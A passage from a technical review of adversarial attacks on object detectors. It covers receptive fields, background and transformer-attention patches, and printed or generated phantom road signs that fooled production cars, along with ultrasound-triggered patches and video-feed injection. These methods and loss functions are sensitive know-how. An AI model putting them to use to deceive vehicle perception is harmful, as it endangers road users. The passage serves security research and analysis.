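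- A value in the third layer depends on three neighbouring values of the second. Their 7-pixel windows start at pixels 1, 5 and 9, and together cover pixels 1 to 15.

So the receptive field grows from 3 to 7 to 15 pixels. With a stride of 1 it would have grown only to 3, 5 and 7. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

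$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For the example, this gives a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. Each stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds, which is why deep networks have such large receptive fields. The article lists 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, three networks that many detectors use to compute their feature maps.

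A pixel outside an output's receptive field cannot change that output. In the street photograph from the first section, the pedestrian stands at horizontal position 432. The proposal stage of the larger Faster R-CNN network has a receptive field of 228 pixels, so its outputs at that position depend on pixels from about 318 to 546. A 40-pixel patch in the top left corner therefore can't change the objectness of an anchor centred on the pedestrian. It could affect the pedestrian's detection only by creating higher-scoring proposals elsewhere that push the pedestrian off the list of 300. ResNet-101 would not have this limit, because its receptive field is wider than the photograph.

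### Why the centre counts for more than the edge

The receptive field in this strict sense is the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel with any influence, however slight. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_{i,j}$, which is how fast an output $y$ changes when pixel $x_{i,j}$ changes a little.

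The influence is uneven because some pixels have more routes through the network to the output than others. With three layers of width 3 and stride 1, an output depends on seven pixels in a row, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to it. If all weights are equal, the centre pixel therefore has seven times the influence of an edge pixel. As layers are added, this pattern approaches a Gaussian (bell curve), which falls off very quickly away from its centre.

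Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a plain stack of $n$ layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$ but the effective field grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so it fills a smaller share of the theoretical field as layers are added. Training widens the effective field. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, it grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, still less than a tenth of the area of the theoretical field, which was 505 pixels wide.

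An attacker is less constrained than these derivatives suggest, because they describe small changes to ordinary images, while a patch replaces thousands of pixels and can move each of them across the whole colour range. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. If each had a thousandth of the influence of a value at the centre, changing all of them in the harmful direction would, to a first approximation, have the same effect as changing 30 central values. If colour values are not clipped to the valid range, this estimated effect has no upper limit, so impossible colours should help most against objects far from the patch.

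### Do detectors rely on the surroundings?

A wide receptive field makes influence possible, but the network must also have learned to use what lies outside the object. These surroundings are useful for detection because boats are usually on water and cars on roads. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the fast detectors with the older R-CNN, which processed each proposed region separately, so a patch outside a region could not affect the computation for that region. Faster R-CNN and YOLO instead process the image once and share the features among all boxes.

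Saha and colleagues built patches that make YOLOv2 miss objects of one chosen class. Each patch was 100 by 100 pixels, just under 6% of the image, and was placed near the top left corner. They tested only on images where the patch overlapped no object of that class. Their loss lowers the class probability at the real objects and does not target objectness.

The score excludes all false positives at the patch, so phantom objects there do not affect it. With one universal patch per class, the average score over the 20 VOC classes still fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, a plain white square and a square of random noise had no effect, so the fall does not come from covering part of the scene.

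The size of the drop varied widely between classes. The universal patch lowered the score for aeroplanes from 79.25 to 29.66 and for trains from 87.59 to 42.07, but for dining tables only from 77.39 to 77.12. Detection of aeroplanes and trains may depend more on their surroundings, but Saha and colleagues did not measure this class by class. On KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, patches of the same kind lowered the score for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 and for pedestrians from 51.7 to 34.2.

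The best evidence that context is responsible comes from their attempts to restrict it. In one they replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 by 1 filters, which stops the receptive field from growing there. In another they pasted objects from one training image into another, so that the surroundings became a poor guide to the class. Their main proposal, Grad-Defense, adds a penalty during training. It computes the derivative of each detection's score with respect to the values of an intermediate layer, normalises the sizes of these derivatives so that they sum to 1, and rewards the network for keeping them inside the detected box:

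$$L = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}$$

where $B$ is the box and $\hat{\beta}_{ij}$ is the share of the total at position $(i,j)$. They then made new patches against each altered detector.

| YOLOv2 version | Without patch | With patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Trained on pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
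| 1 by 1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |

In the last row, the patch has no effect once its influence cannot spread. But this detector is hardly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one is under attack. Small filters limit how much the network sees of a large bus as well as how much it sees around a small bottle. They also reduce the network's capacity, so missing context doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Saha and colleagues got a better trade-off with Grad-Defense, which lost less than one point on clean images but left about half of the damage.

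### Faint changes around the object

Li's group, which had built the whole-image attack RAP, next tried changing only the background. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2019), they fill a few rectangles near the objects with noise too faint to notice. Because the noise is kept this faint, the rectangles are not adversarial patches in the usual sense. The group limits the average squared change inside the rectangles, which allows a typical change of about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 for two-stage detectors and about 8 for one-stage detectors.

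The method groups nearby objects and chooses three rectangles for each group, where the gradient of the loss is largest. They start at least a fifth of the largest object's side away from the objects. At each of up to 250 steps, the rectangles grow a little in the most useful direction and the noise inside them changes to lower the sum of three losses:

$$L_{TPC} = -\sum_j z_j \log s_j^{\hat{c}}, \qquad L_{FPC} = -\sum_j r_j \log s_j^{c'}$$

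$$L_{TPS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j z_j\, \lVert \Delta_j - \bar{\Delta}_j \rVert^2\Big)$$

The switch $z_j$ selects boxes that fit a real object. For these boxes, the true-positive class loss, $L_{TPC}$, raises the score of the strongest wrong class $\hat{c}$ until that class overtakes the right one. In the proposal stage of a two-stage detector, the only wrong class is "background", so the loss lowers objectness. The true-positive shape loss, $L_{TPS}$, pushes the same boxes' predicted offsets $\Delta_j$ away from the correct offsets $\bar{\Delta}_j$. The false-positive class loss, $L_{FPC}$, applies to boxes that overlap a rectangle but no real object, selected by $r_j$, and raises the score of their most likely object class $c'$.

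Li and colleagues attacked 13 detectors on 2,000 COCO images. Combining the three losses lowered the mAP of a VGG-16-based Faster R-CNN from 62.4 to 41.9, and that of YOLOv2 from 46.6 to 22.3. Random noise of the same strength in the same places had almost no effect. Li and colleagues call the combination the strongest attack, which is true for most detectors but not all. For example, YOLOv3 scored lower under the false-positive loss alone (32.7) than under the combination (33.3).

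The five Faster R-CNN versions use different networks to compute features, so they allow a rough check of the receptive-field explanation. The table compares the receptive-field widths that Araujo and colleagues computed for these networks with the damage from the true-positive class loss alone. That loss does not directly reward phantoms in the background.

| Network | Theoretical receptive field (pixels) | mAP without attack | mAP under attack | Fall |
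|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 62.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 |
| MobileNet | 315 | 46.1 | 31.6 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 66.0 | 39.9 | 26.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 31.7 |

The drop was larger for networks with wider receptive fields. These widths are for the networks as image classifiers, and the detectors may use only part of each network, so the values may differ. The one-stage detectors contradict the pattern. Li and colleagues tested three of them with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and in all three the VGG-16 version lost more, despite its narrower field. A wide theoretical field probably helps the attacker, but it can't be the only thing that matters, especially when the rectangles are so close to the objects.

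The group also made a version that puts phantom people in the background. It lowered the mAP of SSD with VGG-16 from 48.3 to 46.4 and that of YOLOv2 from 46.6 to 38.7. mAP is an average over COCO's 80 classes, so losing the whole "person" score could lower it by at most 1.25 points, and the attack must have lowered the scores of other classes too.

None of these effects carried over well to other detectors. Rectangles made using the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN lowered the ResNet-50 version's score only from 64.7 to 61.6.

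### Attention removes the distance limit

In detectors built on transformers, a patch can affect a distant object more directly. DETR, the first well-known detector of this kind, divides a feature map into at least 625 positions and uses attention to combine information from all of them. It computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers, for each position. The similarity between a position's query and each key determines how much that position takes from each of the others. A softmax function turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1. If one key scores 10 points higher than the other 624, and those all score the same, its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+624)$, or about 97%, regardless of distance. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, optimised a patch to raise the similarity between all queries and the one key at the patch. The patch measured 64 by 64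 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image. On 100 COCO images, it reduced the mAP of the DETR version with ResNet-101 from 54.41 to 2.07, while a patch made with the usual loss reduced it to 31.76. Boxes lying mostly on the patch were not counted, so phantoms there cannot explain the fall. The version with ResNet-50 kept an mAP of 21.03. The patches were digital and placed at a position fixed in advance, and the attackers had full access to the model.

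### One pixel to the side

A fixed position turns out to be a large advantage. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, attacked YOLOv3 with a universal patch that lowers the average objectness of all boxes. They counted detections instead of computing mAP, and compared each image with a copy that had a white square in the same place:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_i^{\text{patch}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

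ASR stands for attack success rate, $N$ is the number of images, and the $n_i$ are the numbers of objects detected in image $i$. The white square accounts for objects that the patch merely covers. Phantoms lower the measured success rate because they add to the detections. An image in which one phantom replaces one real object therefore gets a success rate of zero, even though the attack changed what was detected.

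A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, optimised and tested in the centre of the image, reached a success rate of 95%. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues moved it by as little as one pixel, the rate dropped to about 18%. A likely reason is that a layer with stride 2 places its filter at every second pixel, so after a shift of one pixel the filter no longer lines up with the pattern as it did during optimisation. Most of the DPatch results come from a patch fixed in one corner, so they may have the same weakness.

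Placing the patch at random during optimisation raised the rate to 72.1%, and to 73.5% when the position also varied within each batch of training images. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 3.75 points, so the second figure isn't a clear improvement on the first. Patch size mattered much more. In a small test on eight images, patches under 60 pixels wide stayed below 50%, 100-pixel patches passed 90%, and larger ones added little.

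Most of this effect disappeared when the patches were printed. The first printed patches pushed no detection below the threshold of 0.5. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then optimised patches with random colour changes, rotations of up to 15 degrees and widths from 60 to 120 pixels, and report a success rate of 56.1%. They present this as a real-world result, but they describe training runs on COCO images and do not give a number of photographs, so the figure may be a digital score for a patch meant for printing.

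### What limits a printed patch

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, give the most systematic measurements of a printed scene-wide patch. They made the patch with Lee and Kolter's method, printed it on plain paper, and placed it in a room with a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They ran YOLOv3 on the camera's images.

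To test the effect of distance, they pasted the patch digitally at many positions and recorded the detector's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch stopped having an effect once its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. The racket was hard to affect in general, and they suggest that the range also depends on the object, the patch size and the resolution, so 400 pixels is not a general limit.

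The patch had to be large. Its default width was a quarter of the image's width, and it had much less effect at 12% than at 30%. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a patch 10 metres away would have to be almost 3 metres wide to span a quarter of the image. A smaller patch would have to be closer to the camera.

Tilting the patch sideways or backwards by up to 40 degrees did little to weaken it, but turning it like a steering wheel by more than 20 degrees did weaken it. The limit on turning roughly matches the patch's training, which in Lee and Kolter's version included turns of up to 10 degrees. The tolerance for tilt is more surprising, because that training included tilts of only 5 degrees.

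Lighting caused the largest differences between printed and simulated patches. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time and brightened the room. When the picture became overexposed, the printed patch stopped working, and the mAP returned to its level without a patch. Overexposure clips all values above the camera's maximum to the same white, which erases the pattern. Digital brightening over the same range did not weaken the patch, and dimming the room had little effect on the printed one. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which would prevent some of these patch failures.

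Under coloured lamps, the printed patch failed for hues between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. The study's headline figure, a 64% discrepancy between physical and digital results, comes from one such scene, where the mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation. Schack and colleagues produced the imitation with a small neural network trained on 23 images, and say that it did not fully capture the lamp's effect. Some of the discrepancy may therefore be an error in the imitation. All of these measurements come from a single indoor arrangement.

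Newer physical tests mostly concern patches on the object, but they show similar effects of distance and light. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames of printed patches meant to hide people. The patches worked less well farther from the camera, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. They also worked less well in brighter light.

Researchers who attack aerial detectors avoid the distance problem by surrounding each target with patches. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) uses printed patches on car roofs or around the cars to hide them from an overhead detector. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) leaves the target uncovered and reports stronger results than the other attacks it tested, including in black-box tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial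 Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares a roof patch with three rectangles around the vehicle and with two, one on each side. Such patches need to reach only a short way into the vehicle's receptive field, but each vehicle needs its own set, and patches on the ground work only while the vehicle is parked.

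## How is a detector made to see an object that is not there?

In an appearing attack, the phantom is meant to appear where the patch is, so the boxes that matter depend mainly on pixels that the attacker controls. A patch meant to suppress a distant object, by contrast, can act only through the weak outer part of that object's receptive field. An appearing attack needs only one box above the threshold, and NMS doesn't hinder it because NMS keeps the highest-scoring box on the patch. The hard part is keeping that box above the threshold while the camera moves.

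### Lifting a blank wall above the threshold

To make a detector report a stop sign on an empty wall, an attacker has to do three things:

1. Choose the class and the place, and find the boxes that the detector computes there. In YOLO, these belong to the grid cell that holds the centre of the patch.
2. Change the patch until one of these boxes has both a high confidence and a high probability for "stop sign".
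3. Do this for many sizes, positions, angles and levels of brightness at once, so that a single print works from all of them.

The second step works better if the attack raises the confidence before the class probability. YOLO multiplies the two, so raising the class probability has little effect while the confidence is low.

Eykholt and colleagues, who made the first creation attack, therefore describe a loss with two phases. It raises the box's confidence until that passes 0.2, and then raises only the class probability. They chose 0.2 because their YOLOv2 kept every box with a score of at least 0.1, which a confidence of 0.2 reaches once the class probability is 50%. At YOLOv2's default threshold of 0.25, a box whose confidence stayed at 0.2 could never count. The printed formula doesn't match the description:

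$$\text{object} = [P_{\text{box}} > 0.2], \qquad J = \text{object} + (1 - \text{object})\cdot P_{\text{class}}$$

The bracket becomes 1 when the confidence passes 0.2, which removes the class term just when it should take over. The experiments presumably followed the description rather than the formula.

Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the printed pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Using several copies gave the attack more than one chance per frame, and the paper gives no rate for a single sticker. The stickers were more sensitive to size, surroundings and camera movement than the same group's hiding attack. The group attributes this to having used fewer transformations in the third step when making the stickers.

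### A near pattern inside a far one

Designing one pattern that works at all distances is hard. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree horizontal view and the detector receives an image 416 pixels wide. A poster 60 cm wide then spans about 216 pixels at 1 metre, which is about half the image's width. It spans about 43 pixels at 5 metres and 9 at 25 metres, where almost no detail is left.

YOLOv3 detects objects of different sizes with three output grids, of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells. The finest grid is for small objects, and its cells are 8 pixels wide in this example. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) attack only this grid, whatever the distance. They argue that it is the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels. The whole poster is the right size for this grid from far away, but only its middle is from close up, so they nest a smaller pattern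 inside a larger one.

At every optimisation step, they paste the poster into an image at some size and find the index $N$ of the box at its centre. The loss for that box is

$$J = 1 - C_N + \beta \sum_j |p_{N,j} - y_j|^2$$

where $C_N$ is the box's confidence, $p_{N,j}$ its probability for class $j$, and $y_j$ the desired value, which is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for everything else. If the pasted poster is small, the step changes all of its pixels. If it is larger than a set limit, the step changes only the central ones. The centre therefore has to work at both ranges, while the outer part only has to work at the far one.

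In videos of the appearing attack filmed straight on, from 25 metres away to about 1 metre, YOLOv3 detected the poster as a stop sign in 88% of frames indoors and 91.7% outdoors. Zhao and colleagues also tested the poster outdoors from different angles. On a cloudy day, it worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees, and in over 70% at 10 to 15 metres, at angles up to 45 degrees. On a sunny day, the rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which they attribute to reflections. The paper's headline success rate of up to 92.4% is for a hiding attack filmed indoors.

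At 20 to 25 metres, YOLOv3 detected a real stop sign in 93% of frames from the front and in 72% from 60 degrees to the side, so the poster's weakness at long range and wide angles is partly due to the detector's own limits.

The hiding attack, by contrast, worked best from far away. Distance blurs the pattern, which makes the detector less likely to report a sign.

Zhao and colleagues also put the poster beside a road and filmed it with a phone from a moving car. They then ran YOLOv3 on the recorded video, with no vehicle acting on its output. At 30 km/h, it reported a stop sign in 76% of the frames on a straight road and 78% at a crossroads. At 6 km/h, it did so in 63% and 81% of the frames, respectively.

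The poster was made using YOLOv3, but other detectors also detected it as a stop sign in the outdoor videos: Faster R-CNN in 48.2% of frames, R-FCN in 47.4% and Mask R-CNN in 56.2%. SSD, which is poor at detecting small objects, did so in only 8.4%. The hiding attack made using YOLOv3 worked on Mask R-CNN in only about 9% of frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which would make a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create.

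### Logos that a detector reads as signs

Zhao and colleagues' poster shows an odd, noisy pattern that a passer-by might report. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan looked for patterns that could pass as company logos.

They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that has learned to turn a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, in this case a logo of 64 by 64 pixels. They paste the logo into a street image and run a traffic-sign detector on it. The optimisation then adjusts the numbers in $z$ instead of the pixels, so every result is something the generator can draw. The loss has two parts:

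$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \Pr[d(B_i) = c] \;+\; \kappa\left(\log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first part is small when the detector $d$ assigns the chosen class $c$ to the proposals $B_i$. The second part compares the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the numbers in $z$ with 0 and 1, the values used to train the generator. It is zero when they match and about 0.81 when the standard deviation doubles to 2. Without this part, the logos looked artificial.

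A run succeeded if the detector's confidence stayed above 0.9 for five steps in a row within 2,000 steps. Against two versions of Faster R-CNN, 67% and 76% of runs succeeded, but only 5% did against SSD. The attacker needs only one good logo, so a low success rate just means the attack takes longer. About 64% of the logos made on the first Faster R-CNN also fooled the second, and 51% of those made on the second fooled the first. Only 17% of the logos made on the first and 28% of those made on the second fooled SSD.

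Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine of the logos at 20 by 20 cm on ordinary paper and photographed each from six positions. The Faster R-CNN detectors reported many of them as signs with 99% confidence. The researchers also photographed two ordinary logos for comparison, and no detector reported either as a sign. Two is very few, particularly because these detectors distinguish only three broad groups of signs (prohibitory, mandatory and danger), and some ordinary round logos might be mistaken for one of these. The researchers support their claim that people cannot tell the adversarial logos from the generator's other logos with example pictures rather than a survey.

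### Posters from a text-to-image model

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its method, DiffSign, makes posters that look like street art or advertisements. The prompt describes a sign but replaces its most distinctive feature, for example by swapping the word "STOP" for a ghost.

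Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, guided by the text. DiffSign adjusts the initial noise and part of the text input to lower the sum of two losses. The detection loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\; T - s_i)^2$$

where $T$ is the detector's confidence threshold and $s_i$ is the score for the chosen sign in each of the $k$ candidate boxes that best overlap the poster. With a threshold of 0.5, a box scoring 0.3 contributes 0.04 to the sum and a box scoring 0.7 contributes nothing, so the optimisation works only on boxes that are still too low. The restriction to boxes on the poster matters. Without it, the model produced false signs in the background of the picture, and the success rate for stop signs in digital tests was only 19.2%.

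The similarity loss uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to pull the picture towards the substitute feature alone ("with a ghost on it"). Ma and colleagues found that removing this loss raised the success rate from 82.2% to 88.6%, but many of the pictures then contained the word "STOP", which suggests that raising a detector's stop-sign score alone can produce a drawing of a stop sign.

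Stable Diffusion has learned little about Chinese speed-limit signs, and its posters imitating them at first succeeded in only 14.6% of digital tests. Starting from a picture of a real sign and then changing the part of the prompt that describes its number raised the success rate to 82.5%.

The group printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and filmed them outdoors at several angles, from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5, the detector used to make the posters, detected the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. It detected the false 5 km/h limit in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. The overall average was 83.3%.

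They also compared DiffSign with Zhao and colleagues' poster and with NDD, an earlier method that uses a text-to-image model but doesn't steer the picture towards a higher detector score. All methods went through the same digital test, on 1,000 combinations of background, size and rotation. The last column comes from a survey that asked 121 people whether they thought there was a real stop sign in the image.

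| Picture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Average of eight detectors | People answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' poster | 98.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 21% |
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 1.8% | 8.3% | 36.5% | 15.3% | 26% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 31.0% | 39.9% | 71.7% | 45.8% | 68% |
| DiffSign | 92.8% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% | 21% |

The NDD pictures in the second row are a good control because they used the same prompt as DiffSign. Most of DiffSign's success comes from the optimisation, not the subject of the picture. Zhao and colleagues' poster almost never worked on YOLO versions other than the one they made it on. Its 20.4% on Faster R-CNN is also well below the 48.2% in their outdoor videos, but the test conditions differ too much to say why. Results can vary greatly between test conditions. For example, DETR, a transformer-based model, detected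 DiffSign's stop sign in 42.0% of the digital tests but in 99% of frames when the DiffSign group filmed the printed poster in sunshine.

Ma and colleagues then tested two production cars from leading brands, with no access to their software. They drove each car past a poster ten times for each placement, either in front of the car or off to the side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. One car showed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a children-crossing sign, and the overall success rate was 97%. Some commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, so the team moved the car away after each run to clear its memory.

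This is the best evidence so far that an optimised phantom carries over to a real product, but it comes from only a few dozen runs on one sunny afternoon. Neither car was shown a false stop sign (one cannot recognise stop signs at all), and success was judged by a symbol on a display, not by braking. Unoptimised pictures in the same style failed most of the time in the digital tests, but the experiment did not include one as a control poster, so how often these two cars would misread one is unknown.

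### A phantom that waits for a sound

An adversarial poster beside the road affects every car that passes, so it is easy to discover. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that does nothing until the attacker disturbs the camera with sound.

Many cameras measure their own movement and shift the lens or sensor to compensate. Ultrasound at the right frequency makes the motion sensor vibrate and report movement that isn't happening. The camera compensates for it and blurs the picture. The sensor takes readings at a fixed rate $f_s$, so a tone of frequency $f$ appears in its output as a much slower movement of frequency

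$$f_a = |f - n f_s|$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings per second, for example, a tone of 20,050 Hz looks like shaking at 50 Hz. Zhu and colleagues choose the tone so that the false movement goes through one full cycle during each exposure. Every frame then has nearly the same blur, whenever the exposure starts.

They photographed a scene with and without the sound, estimated the strength and direction of the blur, and built it into the optimisation. For a creating attack, the patch has to lower two losses at once:

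$$L_{pos} = -\log(p_{obj}\, p_t) + \zeta L_{reg}, \qquad L_{neg} = -\log\big(1 - \max(p_{obj}\, p_t)\big)$$

The first loss applies to blurred images and rewards a high objectness $p_{obj}$, a high probability $p_t$ for the target class, and a box that fits the patch ($L_{reg}$). The second loss applies to sharp images and rewards a low score in every box. Swapping and adapting the two losses produces a patch that hides a real object when the image is blurred. Zhu and colleagues also describe an "altering" attack, but they tested it only on classifiers, so it doesn't show that a patch can switch labels in a detector.

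In simulation, an attack meant to create a phantom object counted as successful only if the detector detected the object with the blur but not without it. With patches of 48 by 48 pixels in street images, the attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average across Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

For the road tests, they mounted a phone on a small autonomous vehicle and drove it at 5 km/h towards a 60 by 60 cm board. They report only the best 150 consecutive frames out of about 300, which leaves out the part of the approach where the attack worked least well. The table gives the share of those 150 frames with a phantom stop sign.

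| Patch made on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 64.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 92.7% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 71.3% | 77.3% | 95.3% |

The three white-box results average 86.4%. The patch made on YOLOv3 fooled Faster R-CNN more often than the patch made on Faster R-CNN itself. Each row describes a single patch, so the difference may be due to chance.

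The sound limits the attack's range. A 30 cm wide loudspeaker array beside the road, running at 40 watts, produced the phantom in 98% of the best 50 frames at 5 metres, 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres. A transducer smaller than a coin, hidden 5 cm from the camera, needed only 0.08 watts, but the attacker would have to get into the car to place it. Ordinary driving without the sound rarely set off the patch, with false triggers in the best 150 frames averaging 1.1% across different speeds and 2.2% across road surfaces.

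All of this requires a camera that stabilises its image. Zhu and colleagues used two phones, a Samsung S20 and an iPhone 7, which needed tones of 20 and 27 kHz. These tests don't show whether the cameras built into production cars respond in the same way.

### Drawing boxes into a live video feed

A printed pattern is fixed in advance, but an attacker who has broken into the software between the camera and the detector can compute a new pattern as the video runs. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detection*, did this for robots that use the Robot Operating System. Earlier researchers had shown how to intercept and change camera images in that system.

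The attacker marks a region on a web page, and the software adds a faint pattern to the image there. No pixel may change by more than 8 brightness levels, so this is not an adversarial patch in the usual sense. The attack can raise one of three quantities, where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$ and $p_{i,j}$ its probability for class $j$:

$$\max_i\, c_i\, p_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_i c_i\, p_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_i \sum_j c_i\, p_{i,j}$$

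The first method targets the box closest to the target class $t$ and produces one phantom object. The second raises the score for $t$ in all boxes and produces several. The third allows any class. YOLOv3 has 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, and attacks that push thousands of them over the detection threshold can slow the detector.

The paper reports a success rate of about 90% for the third attack, within about 20 iterations according to its abstract but 30 according to its results section. An image counted as a success if the detector reported at least one extra object of any class. The rate could be lower if the object had to be of a chosen class, as it would for an attacker trying to fake a stop sign.

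Each iteration took 41 milliseconds on a graphics card from 2018, so 30 iterations take about 1.2 seconds. The first false box appeared after 7.5 iterations on average with a region of 64 by 64 pixels, and after 4.4 with one of 128 by 128. Regions of 32 by 32 pixels rarely worked, and those smaller than 16 by 16 never did. In video, the attacker can start each frame from the pattern computed for the previous one, which saves most of the computation.

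Although this attack is fast, its faint pattern is useful only if a person is also watching the video and might notice an obvious change. Otherwise, an attacker who can alter the camera's images could paste in a photograph of a stop sign, which any detector would report without the need to optimise a pattern.

### When is a phantom an adversarial error?

A photograph of a stop sign on a wall makes a detector report a stop sign, and it is hard to say that the detector has made a mistake. It has learned what stop signs look like in pictures, and this is a picture of one. Kotuliak and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. For them, a false-positive adversarial object is a natural-looking image $x$ for which

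$$o(x) = \nu \quad \text{and} \quad d(x) \in \{1, \dots, K\}$$

where $o$ is the judgement of a human observer, $\nu$ means "something else", and $1, \dots, K$ are the detector's classes. In other words, a person sees no sign and the detector sees one.

Ma and colleagues tested this in their survey. By their standard, a picture made by NDD with the word "STOP" does not qualify, because 68% of people said it showed a real stop sign. That compares with 90% for an ordinary stop sign and 21% for DiffSign. They also removed features from the prompt one at a time. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector detected one in 82% of images. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. People seem to rely mostly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour.

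However, the wording of the survey question weakens this evidence. Someone who sees a red octagon with a ghost painted on it may well think of a stop sign but still answer that it isn't a *real* one, so the 21% may understate how many people notice the resemblance. Even a plain but obviously fake picture of a stop sign could pass the test, since an honest answer would again be no.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied such plain pictures in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). ADAS are advanced driver-assistance systems, which brake, steer or warn the driver. The team uses "phantom" for the image itself. The abstract posted by IACR (2020), a cryptology research association, describes phantoms as "depthless objects" that these systems mistake for real ones. The team projected human figures onto a road and road signs onto trees, without optimising the images. At night, according to Ben-Gurion University's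 *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Tesla Model X stopped for a projected pedestrian, and a Mobileye 630, an add-on driver-assistance device, gave the driver the wrong speed limit.

Here the detector correctly identifies what the picture shows but mistakes the flat picture for a solid person. The team's proposed countermeasure therefore looks for clues to whether the object is really there. According to Security Affairs, it examines the object's context, its surface and the light it reflects, none of which would be needed just to classify pedestrians better.

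A plain picture of a road sign has stopped a car, whereas DiffSign has so far changed only what a production car displays. The team inserted the sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives the necessary exposure as 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device, or about 13 and 4 frames at 30 frames per second. A driver could read the sign but is unlikely to be looking at the billboard at that moment.

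## How is a real object given the wrong label?

Many boxes with a high "car" score already cover a parked car. A label-switch attack that turns the car into a bus has to lower the "car" score in all of these boxes, raise the "bus" score in at least one, and keep that box on the car. A hiding attack only has to lower scores, and an attack that creates a phantom on an empty wall doesn't have to suppress other boxes, because none there score high enough to conflict with the phantom.

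### Two boxes on one car

Suppose two candidate boxes, A and B, cover the parked car in the street photograph and overlap each other with an IoU of 0.8. The confidence threshold is 0.25, the NMS limit is 0.45, and each box takes the class with its highest score. The scores below are made up.

| Case | Box A (car / bus) | Box B (car / bus) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.04 | One car |
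| Patch switches A only | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.30 | A bus and a car |
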